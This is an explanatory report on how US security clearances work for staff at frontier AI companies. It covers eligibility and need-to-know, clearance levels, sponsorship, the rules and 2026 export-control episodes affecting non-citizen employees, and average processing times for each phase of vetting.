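# Security clearances for AI company staff: adjudication standards, waiting times and continuous vetting

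## What a security clearance is and why AI company staff need one

A security clearance is the United States government's finding that it can trust a person with classified information, which the government restricts by law because its release could harm national security. Soldiers, diplomats and engineers at arms manufacturers have held clearances for decades. AI company staff have come to need them more recently, as their companies' models began to handle subjects on which the government keeps much of its knowledge secret, above all nuclear weapons.

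Suppose a company tests a new model before release and finds that it seems to give dangerous help with a weapon. Nobody on the testing team has worked on weapons, so the team cannot tell whether the model's answer would help an attacker or is wrong. They send it to a federal agency whose scientists can tell. The agency classifies the scientists' conclusion because it is itself information about weapons, whether they find that the answer would work, that it would fail, or that only one line of it matters. The engineers who found the problem then cannot discuss the agency's findings unless they hold clearances. A cleared colleague who reads the agency's reply may not share it with them, or with an uncleared chief executive who has to decide whether to release the model.

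Whether a company's own findings can be classified depends on the kind of weapon they concern. Information becomes classified under either Executive Order 13526 or the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), known as SEAD 4, governs clearance decisions for both. Under the executive order, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that somebody produces for it. This would ordinarily exclude a finding about a pathogen that a company made on its own model with its own money, though the government's reply would be classified. The Atomic Energy Act has no such limit. Its Restricted Data category covers all data on the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, and the Energy Department has long interpreted this to include what private people work out for themselves. Whether that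 interpretation would survive a First Amendment challenge is unsettled, but a company whose model turns out to be good at nuclear weapon design would still be unwise to assume it may share the transcript freely.

In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear stockpile, began testing whether Anthropic's Claude models would help people misuse nuclear knowledge. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed this to be the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, and that the company did not disclose the findings. Anthropic and the NNSA also built a classifier that sorts prompts about nuclear matters into harmful and benign. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes the gap between a security agency and a private firm as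 the hardest part of the work, because the NNSA had to keep some information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic therefore wrote hundreds of artificial prompts, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which confirmed that the scores matched the expected labels. This arrangement probably suits any problem that only requires agreeing on labels, but it is much less useful when engineers need to know why an answer is dangerous.

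Occasions for such conversations are becoming more common. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements support testing in classified environments, and developers frequently hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed. In a memorandum signed a month later, President Trump told security agencies to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies, as Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reported.

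### Eligibility, access and need to know

A security clearance is officially called eligibility. The Security Executive Agent allows officials to grant it only when everything they know about a person shows that doing so is "clearly consistent with the interests of the United States", and tells them to resolve any doubt in favor of national security. Eligibility is a judgment about the person and does not by itself give them access to any classified document or meeting.

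Access is permission to see particular classified information. Under Executive Order 13526, a person must be eligible at the right level, sign a non-disclosure agreement and have a need to know. A person has a need to know when someone authorized to hold the information decides that the person requires that specific information to carry out or assist a lawful government function. Seniority, curiosity and general usefulness are not sufficient grounds.

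Eligibility alone does not give someone access to classified information; they must also need the information for their work. Suppose two engineers at the same AI company have Top Secret eligibility, have passed the same investigation and have signed the same nondisclosure agreement. One maintains the filter that blocks questions about nuclear weapons, and the other installs the company's models on a military customer's servers. If the NNSA offers a classified briefing on a flaw in the filter, the first engineer can attend because they need the information to fix it, but the second cannot. Some people hold eligibility without any access, because the government also requires it for "sensitive" positions, whose occupants could do serious damage even if they never see classified information.

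Recruiters in the field distinguish eligibility from access. In *Personnel Security Specialist*, an advertisement for someone to manage its employees' clearances, OpenAI asks for "active Top Secret eligibility", which is a standing finding, and "current SCI access", which is a permission now in force. For a company planning ahead, a count of employees with eligibility will always overstate how many can attend a given meeting.

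### Levels, tiers and the Energy Department's letters

Executive Order 13526 sorts information by the harm its release could do. Releasing Secret information could cause serious damage to national security, and releasing Top Secret information could cause exceptionally grave damage. A lower level, Confidential, requires the same investigation as Secret, so it matters little here.

Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is classified information about intelligence sources and methods. It is not a level above Top Secret, though it is often mistaken for one. Intelligence agencies divide SCI into compartments. A person needs a further approval to be eligible for SCI, then a separate briefing for each compartment, called an indoctrination or "reading in". Classified information outside the compartments is called "collateral".

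Each kind of eligibility requires a background investigation of a set depth. Trusted Workforce 2.0, the current reform of the system, has three investigation tiers, for low, moderate and high risk, and only the upper two lead to a clearance. Many forms and web pages still use the older names, Tier 3 and Tier 5. A moderate-risk investigation consists mostly of record checks. For a high-risk one, investigators also interview the applicant and people who know the applicant.

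| Eligibility | What it can open | Investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Information whose release could cause serious damage | Moderate risk (formerly Tier 3) |
| Top Secret | Information whose release could cause exceptionally grave damage | High risk (formerly Tier 5) |
| SCI | Intelligence compartments, one at a time | High risk, plus an intelligence agency's approval |
| L (Energy Department) | Restricted Data at the Confidential level; other classified information up to Secret | Moderate risk |
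| Q (Energy Department) | Restricted Data and other classified information up to Top Secret | High risk |

The last two rows exist because nuclear information has its own statute. The Energy Department calls L and Q "access authorizations", which is misleading because they only establish eligibility, and holders must also have a need to know. The department applies the same standards as other agencies. It wrote SEAD 4 into its own regulations in *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2017), noting that it had no discretion in the matter. A Q and a Top Secret clearance require the same depth of investigation and use the same thirteen guidelines, but they cover different information. An AI researcher whose Top Secret eligibility came through a Defense Department contract may still need a Q before the NNSA will discuss weapon design with them.

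### Who does what

The Director of National Intelligence, as Security Executive Agent, writes the clearance rules for the whole executive branch. The agency with authority over the applicant decides ordinary cases and stays responsible for the result.

Most people at an AI company will deal with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War. DCSA investigates most applicants across the government, and it usually makes the decision for contractors' employees as well. If DCSA proposes to deny a contractor employee's clearance and the employee contests it, the case can go to an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA). DOHA's judges publish their decisions with the names removed, and these are the best public record of how the government treats cannabis, foreign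 relatives and debt in practice. The Energy Department holds its own hearings for L and Q clearances.

Several intelligence agencies, including the CIA and the NSA, run their own vetting. They also apply SEAD 4, but they can add a polygraph and they keep their own queues, so a company with both Defense Department and intelligence customers has to work in two systems. Anthropic's advertisement for a *Personnel Security Management Specialist*, apparently from August 2026, says the specialist handles clearance cases from start to finish in the Defense Department's databases and the intelligence agencies' equivalents, for both collateral information and SCI.

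The Suitability, Security, and Credentialing Performance Accountability Council, an interagency group chaired by a senior official from the White House budget office, oversees vetting reform and publishes quarterly progress figures. Most of what outsiders know about current waiting times comes from these figures.

### Sponsorship

People cannot apply for a security clearance on their own. A federal agency or a cleared company must sponsor them and show that their work requires access to classified information. Contractors must also keep their requests to the minimum their work requires, and may not clear people just to have them in reserve. An AI company therefore cannot clear biologists, chemists and security engineers before a hazard appears, though that would be prudent, unless existing government work already gives those people a reason for access.

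A contractor's employee also normally needs an employer that holds a facility clearance. To get one, the company must have a sponsor too, and its most senior manager and its security officer must obtain personal clearances. DCSA vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

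The word "normally" allows for exceptions. SEAD 4 covers experts and consultants as well as contractors' employees, and also people in private companies who fall under Executive Order 13549. That order is the basis of a Homeland Security program that sponsors staff at firms running critical infrastructure. In each case, an agency has to want the particular person cleared.

Sponsorship depends on government work, so politics can also affect it. In early 2026 the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop two restrictions on military use of its models, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Anthropic sued the department, and the court found these measures unlawful in August. Had they stood, Anthropic's employees would probably have lost, contract by contract, the work that justified their access, even with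 clean personal records. Government officials still wanted to talk to the company, though, and in April, while the designation was in dispute, Anthropic was briefing senior officials at several agencies on its Mythos model.

### What the public record shows about cleared staff

OpenAI already has an Industrial Security team with a personnel security function, and it wants to hire a specialist to handle each clearance case from intake to completion. The specialist will check existing clearances, nominate people for access, arrange briefings and visits, keep the government's databases current, and handle the reports that cleared people must make about their lives. OpenAI describes the caseload as "high-volume" and wants someone who can spot cases that have sat too long. Another posting, *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO*, includes building and accrediting classified facilities. A firm with only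 a handful of cleared executives would not need most of this.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) also promises cleared engineers working alongside the government, "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". The researchers better illustrate why staff need clearances, because they would have to understand a classified hazard well enough to change a model. Without such an arrangement, a developer sees little of how its models behave in classified work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took it as undisputed that Anthropic cannot view the prompts the Department of War sends to Claude.

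Anthropic's own program appears to be newer. Anthropic told applicants for its specialist post that they would be the second hire on the industrial security team since the program began. This weakly suggests a modest number of cleared employees, since one experienced officer can support many people. There is even less evidence for Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Their agreements with the Commerce Department provide for classified testing, but government evaluators could do much of that without company staff present. Microsoft and Google have sold cloud services to defense and intelligence agencies for years and must employ many cleared people, but it is unclear how many of them know about frontier models.

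None of these companies has said in its advertisements, agreements or announcements how many of its staff hold clearances, and the government's published totals for clearance holders do not break contractors down by employer. Commercial discretion and caution may both be part of the reason, since a list of AI researchers with access to secrets would be useful to a foreign intelligence service.

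## Choosing whom to put forward, and what to do about non-citizens

A company that expects to discuss a classified hazard with the government must first decide which employees need the government's information about it. The evaluators who test its models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risk need enough detail to reproduce a problem and to tell whether a fix works. Security staff need to know who is trying to steal the model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) and how. Someone who can delay a release needs to know at least the conclusion, because otherwise the evaluators will have to ask for a delay without being allowed to explain why.

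Regulation settles a few of these choices. Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which governs cleared contractors, requires a company's most senior manager, its security officer and the official who runs its insider threat program to hold eligibility, according to the July 2026 text on eCFR, the government's online edition of the code. Other directors and executives can stay uncleared if the government agrees to exclude them formally from classified matters. A company therefore does not have to clear its whole board, and a co-founder who is not a citizen need not prevent it from being cleared, provided that person does not hold one of the three posts.

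### Roles and levels

The clearance level an employee needs depends on the information that the government work involves, and no regulation assigns a level to each job at an AI company. An employee's access cannot exceed the level of the company's facility clearance. The table below is a first guess to take to a sponsor, who may well correct it.

| Role | What they would need to see | Likely request |
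|---|---|---|
| Nuclear evaluators | Weapon design data held by the Energy Department | Q |
| Biological and chemical evaluators | An agency's judgment on whether a model's answer would work | Secret, or Top Secret with SCI if the judgment draws on intelligence about foreign programs |
| Cyber evaluators | Undisclosed software flaws and the methods of foreign hackers | Often Top Secret with SCI |
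| Security staff | Threats to the company; rules for protecting classified material | The facility's level, with SCI for one or two |
| Decision-makers | The conclusion and how sure the agency is of it | The level of the conclusion |

Requesting Top Secret for everyone would mean that nobody has to leave the room, but people who need only Secret would wait much longer for clearance. Top Secret requires the high-risk investigation, which includes interviews. LawAI's *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report on bringing outside AI experts into government during a crisis, puts the wait at several months for Secret and six months to over a year for Top Secret with SCI. A biologist who needs only to read an assessment classified Secret could be doing so while a colleague on the longer track is still waiting to be interviewed.

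Starting with a lower clearance also wastes little work, because investigators do not repeat checks whose results they do not expect to change, such as verifying a degree. But if the contract already requires SCI, the company should request it at the outset to avoid queuing twice.

Nuclear evaluators should probably go first. Temporary Secret eligibility can let other staff start early, but it does not cover Restricted Data.

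Seniority is a poor guide to choosing the rest. *Building AI Surge Capacity* lists eight kinds of people who would be needed in a crisis, including specialists in model evaluation, adversarial defense, hardware and data forensics. When places are few, someone who can both judge a technical finding and change the model is more useful than an eminent scientist who can only judge the finding.

### How many people a company may submit

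Part 117 requires contractors to keep clearance requests to the minimum "necessary for operational efficiency", a standard that sets no numerical cap and leaves some room for argument. A company could reasonably submit two nuclear evaluators for a task that strictly needs one, since people fall ill and resign, but it would struggle to justify ten. The safest practice is to record, for each person, the contract task they will do and the information it requires.

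The rule allows processing to start early in some cases. A company may designate employees who need classified information to negotiate a contract or prepare a bid. The government will process them alongside the company's facility clearance, but they get no access until both clearances are granted. A company may also submit a candidate who has accepted a written job offer in writing, provided the job begins within 45 days of the government granting eligibility. A company can put forward only its own employees and consultants, so a subcontractor has to submit its own biologist.

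### The citizenship rule and its one exception

Executive Order 12968 limits eligibility to United States citizens, as ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens* explains. Naturalized citizens qualify on the same terms as people born in the country, though relatives abroad can complicate their cases. The company must check proof of citizenship itself. It can accept a naturalization certificate or a US passport, even an expired one, but not a green card, which shows only lawful permanent residence.

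The exception is the Limited Access Authorization (LAA). DCSA may grant one when a specific government contract urgently needs a non-citizen's "unique or unusual skills or expertise" and no cleared or clearable citizen is readily available. A non-citizen who is the best person for the work does not qualify if an adequate citizen could do it. A senior official at the contracting agency must approve the request.

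An LAA goes no higher than Secret, and it excludes most of what an AI evaluator would want to see:

- Restricted Data, and the related category of Formerly Restricted Data on the military use of nuclear weapons
- intelligence information
- communications security information, such as material about government encryption
- anything that the government has not cleared for release to the person's own country
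- information from other governments, with a narrow allowance for NATO contracts

An LAA excludes Restricted Data, which rules out nuclear weapon design, and intelligence, which rules out much of what the government knows about foreign hackers and foreign weapons programs. Access to other classified information depends mostly on nationality. A British toxicologist might get an LAA for a Secret project that the Pentagon already shares with Britain. An equally skilled Chinese toxicologist could see almost nothing, because the United States releases so little classified information to China.

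An LAA also takes time. According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, the contractor must first obtain a written disclosure decision or an export license approved by the State Department. The official responsible for the contract must endorse a form, and the contractor must supply an approved technology control plan. The applicant then undergoes the investigation normally used for Top Secret, even though an LAA allows access only up to Secret. Non-citizens cannot get temporary access. The authorization covers one program and ends with it, and DCSA treats any access outside its scope as a compromise of classified information.

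Part 117 reserves Limited Access Authorizations (LAAs) for "rare circumstances", and DCSA's guidance does not include the number granted. A company planning for an emergency should assume it will get none.

### How many AI staff are not citizens

Lawyers and policy writers often repeat that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States are foreign-born or foreign-educated. The figure comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its analysts identified 217 people by combining lists of the most-published researchers, the most-cited and those with the highest h-index (a score that rewards many well-cited papers). Writers usually date the figure to July 2023, but it describes the group as of September 2022. About 74 percent had held university posts while publishing, and most were late in their careers or retired, so they are a poor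 match for the staff of a frontier AI company.

In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) give a similar figure for a different group. Among researchers at American institutions who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019, only 31 percent had taken their first degree in the United States.

Neither figure measures the share of non-citizens, because both can include US citizens. Someone who arrived from Taiwan as a student and naturalized twenty years ago is foreign-born but can hold a Top Secret clearance. An American who studied in Toronto can also hold one, although CSET would count that person as foreign-educated.

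Better data on citizenship exist for technical workers as a whole. The National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators* (2026), using census data from 2023, found that 46 percent of foreign-born workers in science and technology occupations from the 30 largest countries of origin were not US citizens. The share was 48 percent for those born in China and 59 percent for those born in India. A companion table, NCSES's *STEM workforce and the educational attainment, citizenship status, and country or economy* (2026), gives figures by industry. In the information industry, which includes software publishers, 25 percent of technical workers were foreign-born and 49 percent of those were not citizens, so about one technical worker in eight could not have held a clearance.

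The share at a frontier company is probably much higher, because these companies recruit so many people with doctorates. The Association of American Universities reports that 57 percent of computer and mathematical scientists with doctorates working in the United States in 2023 were born abroad. If 49 percent of those born abroad were non-citizens, as in the information industry, non-citizens would make up about 28 percent of these scientists. Applying the 59 percent non-citizen rate among people born in India to CSET's 70 percent gives 41 percent, a plausible upper figure. These estimates are rough because they combine rates from different groups, but they suggest that between a quarter and two-fifths of a frontier company's researchers are ineligible for a clearance.

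Recent recruits may push the share up. NFAP's *AI and H-1B Visas* (2026) reports that international students make up 80 percent of full-time graduate students in computer and information sciences. Business Today's *Why AI firms like Anthropic, OpenAI are filing for more H-1B visas* (2026) reports that certified applications for H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, rose from 10 to 59 at Anthropic and from 20 to 63 at OpenAI between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Not every certified application leads to a hire, and many researchers come on other visas. Each company should therefore use its personnel records to count its own non-citizens before it promises an agency a team.

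### The June 2026 Commerce letter

Non-citizens can lose access to their own company's models even when no classified information is involved. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign person anywhere could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirmed that the order covered its own foreign employees. The company could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

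Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate trigger was a warning from Amazon about jailbreaking, or getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen turned up only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

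On June 26 Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organizations, but only for Mythos 5. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the terms. On June 30 the department withdrew the controls on both models, including those on "deemed exports", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country.

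The legal basis for the letter was shaky. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had told industry in three published opinions that remote use of cloud software was not an export. The firm also found no precedent for using rules about military intelligence in particular countries to require a license for every foreign person in the world. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued. Even without a court ruling, however, the letter kept part of a research staff away from its own work for at least two weeks. A company whose only evaluator for some hazard is a non-citizen would have had nobody to test a fix.

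The withdrawal applied to two models and did not change the department's claim of authority. In November 2026 the department issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers. The announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), concerns data centers in third countries and does not mention AI companies' foreign employees.

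### Company vetting within a technology control plan

Defense contractors and chipmakers have employed foreign engineers near controlled technology for decades, using technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may access which technology and on what conditions. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes that AI companies do the same, with more thorough checks for employees whose access is more dangerous.

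For most staff, the company would only check their immigration status and search for their names on government restriction lists. It would review the "substantive contacts" of employees who query unreleased models or test models for weapons and hacking risks. The term comes from the arms export rules and covers regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. The few people able to copy the raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the closest scrutiny. For them the company could adapt SEAD 4, with a detailed questionnaire and continuing checks.

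An AI company would also have to change how it keeps records. An aerospace firm can log who opened a stored drawing, but an AI model can produce controlled information that isn't in any file, so *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends logging what employees ask internal models and what the models return.

Vetting will not remove every need for a license. Export rules allow some releases to nationals of partner countries without one, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, and the government's policy under the arms export rules is to deny licenses for them. A company may have to keep Chinese employees out of work designed to draw weapons information from a model, while letting them use the model for everything else.

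Passing a company's own vetting does not make an employee eligible for access to classified information, even if the check follows all of SEAD 4, because only the government can grant eligibility. A manager who shares a classified finding with an employee who has passed only company vetting has disclosed it unlawfully. Company vetting also cannot protect employees' access to their own results. If the government classifies a nuclear weapons finding that a vetted non-citizen helped produce, that person may lose the right to see it.

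### Employment law

Federal law mostly forbids companies from responding to the Commerce letter by hiring only citizens. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars employers with four or more staff from discriminating by citizenship status in hiring and firing, and it protects refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents as well as citizens. The Act makes an exception where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires citizenship. This exception covers a post that needs a clearance, but it almost certainly doesn't allow a company to restrict every research vacancy to citizens in case some of the work later becomes classified.

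Export controls also do not give employers a general reason to exclude non-citizens. Permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum do not count as foreign persons under the export rules, even though none of them can hold a clearance. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that it had demanded unnecessary documents from non-citizen hires as part of its export checks.

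A separate law, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, prohibits discrimination by national origin. A company that ran deeper checks only on its Chinese-born employees, including naturalized citizens, would risk a discrimination claim. Basing the depth of checks on each person's access reduces this risk, since everyone who can copy the weights then faces the same questions.

California, where most frontier companies have their headquarters, also regulates investigative reports. An employer that orders one from an outside firm must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get the person's written authorization and let them request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organization that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not hand a counterintelligence assessment to its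 subject. His concern is reasonable where a report would reveal sources and methods, but the law still allows outside firms to run checks that are not secret. Congress could override the procedural duties for a few sensitive posts, as *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* suggests. Government help with vetting, which a presidential memorandum offered in June, might also keep the most sensitive findings out of company files.

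### Whether non-citizens should have wider access

*Building AI Surge Capacity* argues for wider access on practical grounds, because many of the people who best understand these systems are not citizens and a crisis could come before they naturalize. Supporters also worry about where excluded researchers would go. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 leading Chinese-origin researchers working at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had joined Chinese companies or universities. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI, one of China's leading developers. Treating the 87 who stayed as probable spies would be unjust and might drive some of them to leave for China too.

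The counterintelligence case for restricting non-citizens rests more on the pressure their governments can apply than on disloyalty. In June 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee urged the Energy Secretary to restrict Chinese nationals' access to the national laboratories, which had received more than 5,000 visits by them in fiscal 2025. IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the senators cited China's National Intelligence Law, which obliges citizens to assist the state's intelligence work. The number of visits alone is little evidence of theft. But a government can threaten a researcher's parents even if the researcher is loyal to an American employer, and investigators have trouble checking the background of someone who has lived mostly in a country that will not help them.

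The retention figures cannot settle this, because people can pass on secrets without leaving, and those who leave may take none. The figures do support letting vetted non-citizens work on frontier models, where excluding them would deprive a company of a large part of its research staff. The case for showing them classified weapons information is weaker, because one leak could do very great harm and a company with hundreds of researchers can usually find a citizen to read it.

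A cleared citizen still has to work with colleagues who cannot read classified findings. Agencies sometimes write an unclassified version of a finding, called a tear line because officials once printed it at the bottom of the page for the reader to tear off. A company should ask for one whenever it reports a hazard. An uncleared engineer may need to know only which kinds of prompts the filter must now block.

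## The steps from application to decision and how long each takes

Contract's employees who got a first Top Secret decision between April and June 2026 had waited 243 days on average. The average for Secret was 197 days. ClearanceJobs reported these figures from a presentation by Tom Giancoli, a DCSA branch chief, to the National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC), where officials and cleared companies meet in public. The committee met on September 2, according to ExecutiveGov, and these were still the latest industry figures available in early December.

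DCSA splits the wait into three phases:

| Phase | What happens | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | The applicant's form and fingerprints reach DCSA in acceptable condition | 20 days | 21 days |
| Investigation | Investigators check records and, for Top Secret, interview people | 97 days | 59 days |
| Adjudication | An adjudicator decides | 126 days | 117 days |
| Total | | 243 days | 197 days |

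If a company started a Top Secret case on January 4, 2027, and every phase took the average time, investigators would begin around January 24 and finish around May 1, and the decision would come on September 4. A Secret case started the same day would end on July 20, about 46 days earlier, with nearly all of the difference coming from the investigation. This saving is useful but smaller than LawAI's ranges imply, partly because LawAI's upper range includes SCI.

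### The request, the questionnaire and the fingerprints

A case begins with the company's facility security officer, the employee who handles its dealings with DCSA. The officer confirms that the person's contract work requires access and opens a request in the government's system. The applicant then receives an invitation to fill in Standard Form 86 (SF-86) on the eApp website.

On the SF-86, applicants list ten years of addresses, jobs and schools, and name people who can confirm them. They also report relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use, arrests and some mental health history. They sign releases that let investigators obtain their records, and a knowingly false answer is a federal crime. Officials at five agencies told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, that most people need 3 to 10 days to complete the form (*Personnel Security Clearances*,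 2025). A researcher who has lived in four countries and has to track down old landlords may well need longer.

The government intends to replace three forms that agencies have used for over 30 years, including the SF-86, with a single Personnel Vetting Questionnaire (PVQ). The PVQ has simpler questions, and the government plans to fill in answers it already holds. First-time applicants should still expect the SF-86, because DCSA is trying the PVQ on people who already hold clearances and must update their details every five years. DCSA collected just over 300 of these forms between April and June 2026, and the target for using the PVQ in every kind of case is September 2027. Intelligence agencies could take longer. Jennie Hardy, now an industry member of the advisory committee, complained at its May 2025 meeting that their security staff showed no intention of modernizing, according to NISPPAC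 (2026). At the next meeting, in March 2026, the Director of National Intelligence's office said it was building a version of the form for classified networks.

When the applicant has finished the form, the security officer checks that it is complete. The rules for contractors forbid the company to use anything it learns from the form, such as a past bankruptcy, for any other purpose. The company also arranges for electronic fingerprints, which DCSA needs for the FBI's criminal records check.

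DCSA rejects some submissions, commonly because the package is incomplete, fingerprints are missing or the request is for the wrong level of investigation, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. Correcting a rejected case takes an average of 12.5 days. The rejection rate fell from 3.4 percent in the second quarter of fiscal 2026 (January to March) to 2.9 percent in the third (April to June), still above the target of 1 percent.

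Rejections add only about a third of a day per case when averaged over all cases, so better paperwork would barely change the national averages. Better paperwork matters more to a company with a small team. If a company submits 20 people and each faces the average risk, there is roughly a 45 percent chance that at least one case is rejected. The risk for contractors is unknown. Participants at the September meeting asked DCSA for rejection rates, and officials said the data probably existed but they would first have to define what to count.

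Security officers also catch mistakes before a form gets that far. Officials told GAO that correcting and resubmitting one takes 2 to 5 days. DCSA officials said they find errors in 5 percent of applications, while officials at the US Agency for International Development said they find them in half.

For years, the official figures left out up to 15 days that people spent completing and correcting the form, because the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) started counting only when the applicant submitted it. ODNI told GAO that a new measure, due in fiscal 2026, would include this time. DCSA says its September figures follow the new guidance, so the 20 days for initiation probably include it. A company that needs a margin in its schedule could still add a week or two.

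### The investigation

DCSA carries out about 95 percent of the government's background investigations, including most of those for contractors. Investigators first check FBI files, credit reports, and police and court records, and confirm the applicant's jobs and education. In a Top Secret case, they then go over the form with the applicant in an interview and talk to colleagues and neighbors.

These interviews do not have to be in person. In its strategic plan, DCSA (2026) aims to make virtual interviews the default, which would help a company whose staff and their former colleagues live far apart. Agencies are also moving to updated investigation standards under Trusted Workforce 2.0. The FBI became the first agency approved to use them in April 2026, and the rest have until the end of fiscal 2027.

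The investigator writes a report of what they found, including facts in the applicant's favor, but does not recommend a decision. The case then moves to adjudication.

Investigations have become much quicker. Excluding the slowest tenth of cases, DCSA's average time for a high-risk (Top Secret) investigation fell from 157 days in summer 2025 to 67 days in spring 2026, and its average for a moderate-risk (Secret) investigation fell from 68 days to 49. Contractors' employees benefited less than they might have, because their files then joined a longer queue for a decision.

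### Adjudication

An adjudicator reads the report and weighs it against SEAD 4. They can grant eligibility, start the process of refusing it, or ask for more information. The measured waiting time ends when the decision appears in a government database. DCSA makes 85 percent of the government's national security clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting (PV)* (2025).

Adjudication takes 126 days for Top Secret clearances and 117 for Secret. Top Secret files contain interviews that most Secret files lack, so the gap would be wider than nine days if reading and judging the files took most of the time. Most files probably spend most of this phase waiting for an adjudicator to start on them.

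DCSA created much of the adjudication queue by speeding up investigations. Donna McLeod, a senior DCSA adviser, told the advisory committee (NISPPAC) in March 2026 that working through the investigations had sent a "massive influx" of cases to adjudicators. DCSA's slides, published with the meeting's minutes, show that Top Secret cases under investigation for Defense Department contractors fell from about 12,300 at the end of September 2025 to 4,900 on February 21, 2026, while those awaiting adjudication rose from 1,600 to 3,000. The contractors' Secret cases awaiting adjudication rose from 4,200 to 9,100 over the same period.

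McLeod expected a marked improvement by the following quarter because adjudicators were concentrating on new cases that raised no issues. The September figures show no obvious improvement, but DCSA had changed its counting method by then, so the comparison is uncertain. The policy should help applicants with clean records, but those whose files need more work, perhaps because they have relatives abroad, may wait longer while adjudicators handle simpler cases.

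Applicants can now see a little more of their case's progress. eApp sends automated emails about case status, and DCSA has opened an online portal that tracks applications. DCSA also plans to give applicants average times for their type of case.

### What SCI and polygraphs add

After the Top Secret decision, the government customer must still nominate anyone who needs SCI and have them read in. Contractors have complained about the nomination process for some time. LaToya Coleman, who represents industry on clearances, told the committee in March that efforts to improve it had made no progress in over a year.

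The best evidence that the delay is large comes from a pilot program in the Department of the Air Force. Jeff Spinnanger of the Department of War said the pilot had cut SCI processing times by 60 to 80 percent and let contractors bill about $100 million a year for work they otherwise could not have billed. The minutes don't give the old or new processing times in days. Spinnanger promised to press the other services to copy the pilot, but a company whose customer is outside the Air Force cannot count on the faster process.

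Polygraphs are even harder to plan for. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (March 2026) lists polygraph backlogs among the reasons many people wait six months to a year, or longer for Top Secret, but gives no average for the test itself. The intelligence agencies that rely on polygraphs also have weak data on their processing times. In 2023, their inspector general found that several of the seven intelligence organizations it reviewed did not record these times accurately, and that the seven did not calculate them in the same way.

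### Why the published figures disagree

The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, reported that a high-risk investigation took 60 days in the same quarter in which contractors' employees waited 243 days. Its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* also describes investigation as the longest phase of vetting. In DCSA's industry figures, however, adjudication took longer than investigation, at 126 days compared with 97. These figures differ mostly because they measure different things.

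| Days | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| 60 | High-risk investigations by DCSA, fastest 90 percent, from the council's supplement |
| 67 | The same measure for the same quarter, from the council's main report |
| 82 | High-risk investigations by DCSA, all cases |
| 97 | The investigation phase of contractors' Top Secret cases, all cases |
| 243 | Contractors' Top Secret cases from start to finish, all cases |

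The seven-day difference between the first two figures has no stated explanation. The next 15 days come from including the slowest cases. Since Congress set the rule in 2004, agencies have reported the average for only the fastest 90 percent of cases. The council switched to counting every case in its report for the third quarter of fiscal 2026. If the fastest 90 percent average 67 days and all cases average 82, the slowest 10 percent must average about 217 days. The same calculation for moderate-risk investigations gives 129 days. A company that clears ten people can therefore expect one of them to take far longer than the rest.

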